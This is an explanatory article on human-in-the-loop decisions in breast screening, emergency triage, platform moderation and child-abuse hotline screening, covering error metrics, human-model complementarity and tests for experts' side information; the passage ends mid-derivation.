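# Human-in-the-loop decisions in healthcare, content moderation and child maltreatment hotline screening

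## Human-in-the-loop decisions in hospitals, on platforms and at child abuse hotlines

In a human-in-the-loop decision, a computer model assesses a case and a trained person reviews the model's output before or soon after it takes effect. Developers usually build the model by fitting a formula to thousands of past cases. Its output is often a risk score, an estimate of how likely an outcome is, such as cancer in a mammogram, a breach of a platform's rules in a post, or a child's removal into foster care. Hospitals, social media companies and child protection agencies all work this way, largely because cases arrive faster than skilled people can examine them. How much the person adds depends mainly on what information they have and who makes the final decision.

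### A mammogram and an emergency patient

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every one and a half to two years. Two breast radiologists normally read each mammogram, because the second reading catches cancers that the first one missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Because breast radiologists are scarce, Lång and colleagues ran a randomised trial, MASAI, of a model that could make some of those second readings unnecessary.

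In the trial, a commercial program called Transpara analysed the images and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts roughly a tenth of all examinations at each number. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. They first read the images without the program's marks and then, for scores of 8 and above, with its marks on suspicious spots. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes how Swedish screening radiologists also know the woman's biopsy history and any symptom she has reported. Two radiologists could settle a difficult case in a consensus meeting. The radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

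Most of the trial's 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and nearly all of those show no cancer. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,027 recalls and 262 cancers among the 52,872 women in the group with standard double reading, so about three in four recalls were false alarms. A false alarm means more imaging, perhaps a biopsy, and some anxious weeks. A missed cancer may surface between screening rounds, and such cancers generally have a worse prognosis. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20 to 30% of these cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

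Emergency physicians in the United States see 530,855 patients a year with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, and must decide whether to admit or discharge each one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 of these decisions in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: two blood values, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease, black stools or fainting with the bleed. Guidelines regard patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. Unlike the score, the physician can examine and question the patient. An unnecessary admission takes up a bed and may lead to an invasive and costly endoscopy, while a patient wrongly sent home may come back in a worse state or die.

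### A reported post

Social media companies deal with far larger numbers. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes an announcement in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, refers to "billions of pieces of content". Suppose a user reports a post as a scam. A model uses the post's words and images, and often data about the account, to estimate the chance that the post breaks a rule. In a common design, the platform removes the post at once if that chance is very high, leaves it up if it is very low, and sends anything in between to a reviewer. The reviewer sees the post, the written rule and sometimes the surrounding conversation, and can draw on knowledge of slang, local politics and irony. Older moderation models sometimes failed on satire and on shifts in everyday language.

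Large language models are now taking over much of human reviewers' work. At Meta, they had replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The company planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. People are to keep making the most complex decisions. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Critics inside the company object that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts and that Meta has too few measures of their performance, which Meta disputes.

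A wrong removal takes away someone's speech or business, and a wrong decision to leave a post up can expose thousands of people to fraud. Most single errors do less harm than a missed cancer, but they add up. An error rate of one in a thousand across a billion posts gives a million wrong decisions.

### A hotline call

Child protection agencies in the United States received an estimated 4.365 million reports of abuse or neglect in fiscal 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Staff screened in 47.1% of them, meaning they opened an investigation or a milder official response, and screened out the rest. (CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower total, 4,087,496, which leaves out the estimate for states that cannot count the calls they close.) Many reports describe no abuse or neglect, or give too little information to act on.

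In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed the screening process in a large Colorado county. A caller describes a worry about a child, and a hotline worker writes it down. Three in four callers are teachers, police officers, doctors or others with a legal duty to report. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers hears the account read aloud, looks up the family's history and then, usually through its supervisor, consults a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The discussion takes minutes. The score estimates how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. It is based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and does not use the allegation in the current call. A child with no history can therefore score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even though state law requires an investigation.

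The team has to agree unanimously, and it screens in about 30% of reports. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker makes the decision and has a similar score from a tool called the AFST. Kentucky's hotline uses a structured questionnaire that produces an automated recommendation, and a consultation stage comes before the final screening decision, according to the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*.

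Agencies cannot visit every family. If they pass over a child in danger, the abuse may continue and, in the worst cases, kill the child. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) estimates that 2,000 children died of abuse or neglect in fiscal 2023. Using Californian records, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. An unnecessary investigation subjects parents and children to questions about abuse that did not happen, and it uses up a visit that another child needed. When the team screens out a report, the family often never learns that anyone called, so it cannot point out a mistake.

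### Counting the errors

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them concern a child in real danger. A model flags 200 of the reports, including 70 of those 100.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 130 harmless reports that the model flagged are false positives, and the 30 dangerous ones that it did not flag are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous reports that the model flags, which is 70 out of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of harmless reports that it does not flag, which is 770 out of 900, or about 86%. The model is correct in 35% of the cases it flags.

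Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 reports that the model sorts correctly, is 84%. This measure is nearly useless when the outcome is rare, because a model that never flagged a report would score 90% while missing every child in danger.

Rarity also governs how far to trust a flag. Writing *p* for the share of cases that are dangerous:

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

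With *p* at 10%, the result is the 35% above. If only 1% of reports were dangerous, about 5% of the same model's flags would be correct. This effect also occurs in mammography. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a specificity of 98.5% for standard double reading, but three in four recalls were false alarms because so few of the women had cancer.

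When a score is above a threshold, the agency flags the report or the hospital admits the patient. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. Alur and colleagues measured this tradeoff for patients with bleeding. About 42% of these patients went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die within 30 days.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
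|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

For every 1,000 patients, switching from the physicians' decisions to a threshold of 1 would avoid roughly 50 unnecessary admissions but miss about four more patients who needed care. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission, which statistics cannot determine. Guidelines set a strict standard of at least 99% sensitivity.

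A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 14 in every 100 cases given a 14% risk go on to have it. The Colorado tool's 1-to-20 scale is easy to misread. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 to 48%, so even at the top of the scale more than half of the children are likely to stay at home. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams appear to have discussed only the score.

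A model that assigned a 10% risk to all 1,000 reports in the example would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose among them. Ranking ability is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and the Colorado model reached 0.76.

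Calculating any of these figures requires eventually finding out which cases were dangerous. In the invented example, we assumed that 100 were. A real hotline investigates fewer than half of its reports and has only indirect evidence about the others.

### The jobs a person can have

"Human in the loop" covers several quite different jobs. The Colorado team receives the model's score as advice, weighs it and decides. A person can also advise the model. Alur and colleagues used physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients as one more input to a statistical prediction, which makes the physician an adviser whose opinion is weighted according to past data.

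A second reader judges a case that another person or a program has also judged, and the independence of that reading varies. In the Swedish trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's judgment. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without access to the program's result. Cases with a top score from the program then went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had found nothing.

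Under deferral, the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person, as in Meta's plan for complex posts. This saves the most labour, but its obvious weakness is that when the model is confidently wrong, the case never reaches the person who might have noticed. A person with a veto can stop a default action. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, the Swedish radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that in Allegheny County a supervisor holds the veto, so when the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the call worker needs the supervisor's approval to close the report. An auditor reviews individual decisions afterwards, usually a sample, to find out where the model or the reviewers go wrong.

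People who label training data influence a system's output without deciding individual cases. Transpara's developers had more than 10,000 cancers annotated in old mammograms. Those annotations affect every score the program gives, but the annotators decided nothing about any woman in the trial. A decision about a case can also become training data. A Meta reviewer who ruled on a user's appeal was in the loop for that post, and Meta later used such rulings to train its language models. A manager who supervises a system by watching weekly error rates and adjusting the threshold may prevent thousands of mistakes, but never looks at the particular post or child and so cannot correct the decision about it.

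### Why experts still decide

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people: clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information and forms a judgment, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the same information, often by simple addition. The rules often did better, and the finding has held up well. In 1986 Meehl wrote that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". Rules do better partly because they always give the same answer to the same facts.

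Seventy years later, physicians still admit patients and social workers still screen calls, partly because of habit and law. Grimon and Mills, for example, could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided, because that was neither legal nor practical. A better reason is that people may know something the algorithm doesn't. Meehl gave the example of a man who has just broken his leg, but whom a rule expects to go to the cinema that evening. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the rule. Alur and colleagues make the same point about the emergency room, where the physician can examine the patient and the algorithm has only the structured record.

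Another reason is that the rule may predict the wrong thing. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that studies in Meehl's tradition typically treat the recorded outcome as the whole aim of the decision. A hotline model can predict foster placement better than every social worker and still miss children who need help at home. The bleeding data show a milder version of this problem. Admitting only patients who score above 7 is the right decision for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians' decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which is the error the physicians were trying to avoid.

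None of this proves that a person's review is worthwhile. If it is, it should help in at least one of three ways. Decisions may become more accurate because the person and the model make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when their judgments are combined. The person may have information that the model lacks, such as the broken leg or the content of today's call. Or the person may audit cases that the model passed over and find errors that the records would not otherwise show.

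## When a person and a model together are more accurate than either

A person and a model show complementarity when they make fewer errors together than the better of them makes alone. If a radiologist is right on 90% of scans and a model on 92%, the pair has to exceed 92%. Many studies test a weaker claim, that people do better with the model than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this human augmentation in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* A pair that scored 91% would show augmentation, but the hospital would get more accurate diagnoses by using the model alone.

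Where the law or medical ethics requires a person to decide, the model can't be used alone, so the right thing to measure is augmentation, which means that the person is more accurate with the model than without it. Keeping a person in the loop for the sake of accuracy requires complementarity, which means that the person and the model together are more accurate than either alone.

### Settling disagreements

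Suppose a radiologist and a model each give a yes-or-no diagnosis on the same 1,000 scans. The radiologist gets 100 wrong and the model gets 80 wrong, including 30 that both get wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

When the person and the model are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the 30 errors they share. They disagree on 120 scans, and one of them is right each time. An arbiter who always knew which one was right would leave only the 30 shared errors. Tossing a coin would settle 60 of the disagreements wrongly on average, for a total of 90 errors, compared with 80 for the model alone. Always siding with the model settles 70 of the 120 correctly, or 58%, so the pair has to settle more than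 58% of the disagreements correctly to beat the model.

Complementarity therefore has two conditions. The errors must differ, and someone or something must be able to tell who is right when the person and the model disagree. In symbols, let *P*, *M* and *B* be the shares of cases on which the person, the model and both are wrong, and let *q* be the share of disagreements settled correctly:

disagreements = *P* + *M* − 2*B*

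errors of the pair = *B* + (1 − *q*) × (*P* + *M* − 2*B*)

If the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats it when

*q* > (*P* − *B*) / (*P* + *M* − 2*B*)

The overlap *B* matters a great deal. If the errors in the example were independent, the radiologist and the model would share only about 8 of them, and a perfect arbiter could remove nearly all the rest. If the radiologist also missed every one of the 80 scans that the model got wrong, they would disagree on just 20 scans, the model would be right on all 20, and nobody could improve on it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the overlap as a correlation *ρ* between the two sets of errors:

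*B* = *P* × *M* + *ρ* × √(*P*(1 − *P*) × *M*(1 − *M*))

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.27. Experiments also show the effect of overlap. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports smaller gains on a task with Amazon book reviews, where the model's errors correlated more strongly with people's. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) reports that pairs did better than either the person or the model alone, but only by 3 to 4%, because there were few cases that only one of the two could handle.

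The second condition is more practical when stated in terms of overrides. Each time the person correctly overrides the model, the pair avoids one of the model's errors, and each wrong override adds an error. So if nobody changes the answers on which the person and the model agree, the pair is more accurate than the model exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. This is the 58% rule in another form. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this and also show that the pair is more accurate than the person when more than half of the switches to the model's answer are right.

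They also collected seven clinical studies in which clinicians diagnosed alone, then saw a model's answer and gave a final diagnosis. In five of the seven, the researchers simulated the model. The last column of the table comes from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding potential, endoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
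| Heartbeat traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Bowel inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

A person and a model together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. The knee study, with 12 radiologists, shows how they failed to be in the other four. The radiologists and the model disagreed on 507 readings, and the final answer was right on 49% of them, while following the model every time would have been right on 56%. The largest gain, on spinal fractures, is weak evidence because it comes from seven orthopaedists who looked at only 12 images.

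In the four failures, clinicians seem to have overruled the model too often. Campagner and colleagues' counts show that clinicians kept their first answer in 68 to 87% of disagreements, and when they did so they were wrong more often than right. This seems inconsistent with the paper's explanation for the failures, a "dominance trap" in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

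### Experiments with earlier models

Vaccaro and colleagues studied how often pairs achieve complementarity across a much wider range of tasks. Their meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used models older than today's generative systems. Each experiment had to measure people alone, the model alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues put the different measures on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

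On average, the combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain that shows augmentation. But they scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the model alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity on average.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the model performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the model when the model was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled papers reports both outcomes with a model that was 73% accurate on each of several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the model, so always accepting its answer would have been more accurate. The same pool of participants identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the model.

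Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer. This hypothesis fits the clinical studies above, where the pair was less accurate than the model alone in every study in which the model was more accurate than the clinicians. If true, it would matter a lot in practice, because in more than 95% of the pooled systems a person made the final decision and so had to judge between their own answer and the model's.

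Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the model alone on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and may have done better on creating content such as text or images (+0.19, from only 34 comparisons and not clearly different from zero). Recalling a woman after a mammogram, removing a post and screening in a hotline report are all decisions. Showing the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, even though researchers had given both a lot of attention.

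These averages cover crowdworkers as well as doctors, and results varied enormously between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because the baseline is whichever of the person or the model scored higher in each experiment, and some of those higher scores are luck.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for new studies and extract the numbers, and the researchers check small samples of the work. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the model alone, so more than nine in ten could not be used to tell whether there was complementarity.

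### How radiologists weigh a model's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) used an experiment with 227 professional radiologists to explain why good advice can fail to help. They first circulated the results in 2023, and the model, CheXpert, dates from 2019. CheXpert estimates the probability of various findings from a chest X-ray and uses no other information about the patient.

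The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw the model's probabilities and the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), changing each independently. Some radiologists read the same patients both with and without the model. For each finding, the radiologist gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

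The model ranked cases more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. A statistical formula that combined the model's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the model's prediction lacked. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

Seeing the model's prediction did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the model's. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a finding was absent but reduced it when the model's probability was in the middle range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

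To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematics for combining evidence. Under the rule, a radiologist starts from their own odds that a finding is present and adjusts them by whatever the model's prediction adds. The researchers fitted this equation, in which log odds are the logarithm of the odds:

final log odds = *b* × (evidence from the model) + *d* × (radiologist's own log odds)

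Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that is new to them. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this error automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the model's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

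Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the model also gives 40% because of the same shadow. The model's prediction adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 40%. A radiologist who mistook the prediction for independent evidence and gave it full weight would raise the estimate to 64%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 47%.

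A radiologist who gives the model too little weight still moves their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, so this error cannot do harm by itself. Counting the same evidence twice, however, can move the estimate in the wrong direction. When the model gave a probability between 20 and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas Bayes' rule would have lowered them.

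The five specialists had seen the clinical history, which put the model at some disadvantage, but the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the model's prediction.

Radiologists may also change how they use a model over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that had introduced a program to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the scans that the program flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the program was reliable, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which. Patient mortality did not change.

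### Physicians with language models

Language models are much harder for a person and a model together to outperform. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

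A later trial suggests that part of the problem was how the physicians used the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The model alone scored 87%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

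This is a large gain for the clinicians, but there is no sign that they and the model together were more accurate than the model alone. The difference between the model alone and the assisted groups was not statistically significant, so we can't tell from the trial whether the clinicians made the model's answers slightly worse or left them about as good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that physicians with a model did not consistently do better than the model alone.

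Most other recent studies test only whether the model helps the physician, and their results vary. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases of rare disease, then diagnosed them again after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59 to 83% among senior ones. In a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, physicians worked faster with the model but were no more accurate, according to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

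Written cases also limit what these trials can show. Someone has already examined the patient, decided which findings matter and typed them out. The physician and the model therefore have the same information, which removes one of the main reasons for their errors to differ. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that such tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

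In open-ended diagnosis, there are many possible diseases, so a physician and a model can both be wrong and still disagree, which at least signals a problem. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that they can also reach an answer that neither proposed at first. The calculation for yes-or-no decisions therefore understates how accurate the pair can be in principle.

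### When the model is clearly stronger

Suppose a better model errs on only 20 of the 1,000 scans, while the radiologist still errs on 100, and 10 of those errors are shared. They now disagree on 100 scans, and the model is right on 90 of them. A very perceptive radiologist might catch eight of the 10 errors that only the model makes. But if they also wrongly overrule the model on 22 scans, the pair makes 34 errors, while the model alone makes 20. To beat the model, the pair would have to settle more than 90% of disagreements correctly, and even settling all of them correctly would remove only 10 of the model's errors.

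The physician Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and their co-authors extend this reasoning in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that generative models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks, from questioning the patient to managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians who rely on them lose skills. Once a model is consistently better, they write, people assigned to correct its errors will probably make the results worse.

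The meta-analyses and the trials with language models support this as a statement about average accuracy when the person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision, which is the usual arrangement. Other arrangements might do better. Agarwal and colleagues' formula outperformed a model that was better than most radiologists, so a person can contribute useful information without being good at making the final decision. A statistical rule could make that decision instead, as when Alur and colleagues used physicians' decisions as one input to a prediction. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations also did better when the person and the model handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways too. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol recommend dividing the work this way in radiology, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists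 urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it can make sense to keep a person who prevents a few very serious errors, even if the model is more accurate overall. If the eight errors that the radiologist caught were missed cancers and the 22 wrong overrides were unnecessary recalls, many patients would accept the extra false alarms. The hospital would need evidence that the person catches the serious errors, which a trial can't provide if it reports only a single accuracy score.

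Better decisions may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to the JAMA essay by arguing that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution. A large trial in primary care found that a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The trial tested clinicians using a model, and a model working alone would also have to be shown to improve patient outcomes.

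In EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. He may well be right, but his point mostly supports keeping physicians for reasons other than diagnostic accuracy.

In *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*, Ackerson (2026) argues that clinicians notice things the model never receives. Ackerson recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit where, more than once, the brain scans and coma score showed no change in a patient, but Ackerson sensed that something was wrong, acted on it and changed the outcome. If clinicians often have information of this kind, their errors will differ from the model's no matter how well the model reads the chart. But Ackerson describes only the times when the instinct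 was right. To judge whether such instincts improve on the data, we would also need to know how often a clinician acted on one and the patient was fine.

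## Information the expert has and the model lacks

Researchers can partly test whether a clinician's instinct adds anything to the data. They compare patients with matching model inputs and check whether those who worried the clinician later did worse. If so, the clinician probably has side information, meaning information about a case that the model's inputs do not contain.

An emergency physician who examines a bleeding patient may have a lot of information that a risk model lacks. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine recorded facts, and none of them is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The hospital's records may not mention the drug either, particularly if the patient rarely sees a doctor, but the physician can ask. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and proposes a statistical test for whether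 experts use information that is unavailable to the model.

### Less accurate but better informed

An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information that would improve the model's predictions. Suppose two factors determine the severity of a bleed. A recorded factor, such as a blood value, moves it 5 points up or down from the average, and an unrecorded one, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, moves it another 1 point up or down. A model that uses only the recorded factor is always wrong by 1 point, while a physician who notices both factors but counts each as 1 point is always wrong by 4. But a model given both the blood value and the physician's estimate could work out whether the patient takes blood thinners, and then predict the severity exactly.

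Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found this pattern in a non-medical task. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had solved it. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, and the best set of guessers was right 67%. But among groups that the model rated about equally likely to have succeeded, people's guesses still helped predict which ones had.

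More information can also make judgments worse. *Man and machine* (2026) points out that a judge may consider a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which the data behind a risk score do not capture, but that fatigue and the defendant's demeanour can also influence the judge. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. A test for whether experts have information the model lacks has to separate knowledge of the case from this kind of noise.

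### Swapping decisions between identical patients

The 2023 test does this by pairing patients who are identical on every input to the model. In some pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need care. If the physicians had no useful information beyond the model's inputs, the patient who needed care would be the admitted one only about half the time. With *X* for the inputs, *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the expert's judgment, the researchers test the hypothesis

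*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that *Ŷ* tells someone who already knows *X* nothing more about *Y*.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the 3,617 patients with acute bleeding. For these patients, most thresholds on the score were more accurate overall than the physicians. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values for all nine inputs. In 956 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, swapping would have added mistakes in 42 and removed them in 2.

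To test whether this could be luck, the researchers created 1,000 artificial datasets by swapping the decisions in each pair at random. None had fewer mistakes than the real data. The result also holds however much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary admission, because every harmful swap adds one of each.

The finding applies to any model restricted to these nine inputs, however sophisticated, because such a model must give the same prediction for patients with identical inputs. But the test needs patients whose inputs match, and with hundreds of inputs, hardly any two patients would match. Even with nine, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly when the researchers formed as many pairs as they could, so the physicians could have distinguished some of those patients by their recorded values.

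### Patients that no model can tell apart

Even when enough patients match, the test doesn't show which of them benefit from a physician's judgment. In a random 80% of the same data, the patients had 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, and most combinations occurred only a few times. Alur and colleagues' 2024 framework therefore uses larger groups. Patients in a group can have different recorded values, as long as the differences would not help a model predict who needs care.

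The researchers first choose a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to three levels of yes-or-no questions. The choice can reflect what a hospital has the data, computers or staff to run. A group of patients is algorithmically indistinguishable if, within the group, every model *f* in the class satisfies

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α*

Covariance, written Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and *α* is a small number. If *α* is 0, no model's predictions have any linear relationship with who in the group needs care. A model can still be very useful for sorting patients into groups, since one group might have an average risk of 10% and another 90%, but it can do little to separate the patients within a group.

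Computer scientists call a division of all patients into such groups a multicalibrated partition. One way to find one is boosting, in which a program starts with rough predictions, groups patients with similar predicted risks, and searches the class for a model that would improve the predictions within one of these groups. It updates the predictions and repeats the search until no model improves them much.

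Within each group, the researchers then fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the physician's judgment:

predicted outcome = *γ* + *β* × *Ŷ*

*γ* and *β* can differ between groups. If the physicians' judgments are uninformative in some group, *β* is 0 there and they don't affect the formula's output. If their judgments are informative but overcautious, the formula corrects for the caution.

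### Why the physician's judgment can beat every model in the class

Alur and colleagues prove that this formula is at least about as accurate as the best model in the class, and that its advantage grows as the physician's signal gets stronger. They measure accuracy by squared error, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a patient who needed care and 0 for one who didn't.

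Consider a single group, and start with the models. If everyone in the group has to get the same prediction, the best choice is the group's average outcome. Its squared error is Var(*Y*), the variance of the outcome. The squared error of any model *f* is

Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2Cov(*f*, *Y*) + (average of *Y* − average of *f*)²

The second and fourth terms can't be negative, and Cov(*f*, *Y*) is at most *α*. The error is therefore at least Var(*Y*) − 2*α*, so no model in the class beats the constant prediction by more than 2*α*.

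Now add the physician. With the best choice of *γ*, the squared error of the line is

Var(*Y*) − 2*β*Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*) + *β*²Var(*Ŷ*)

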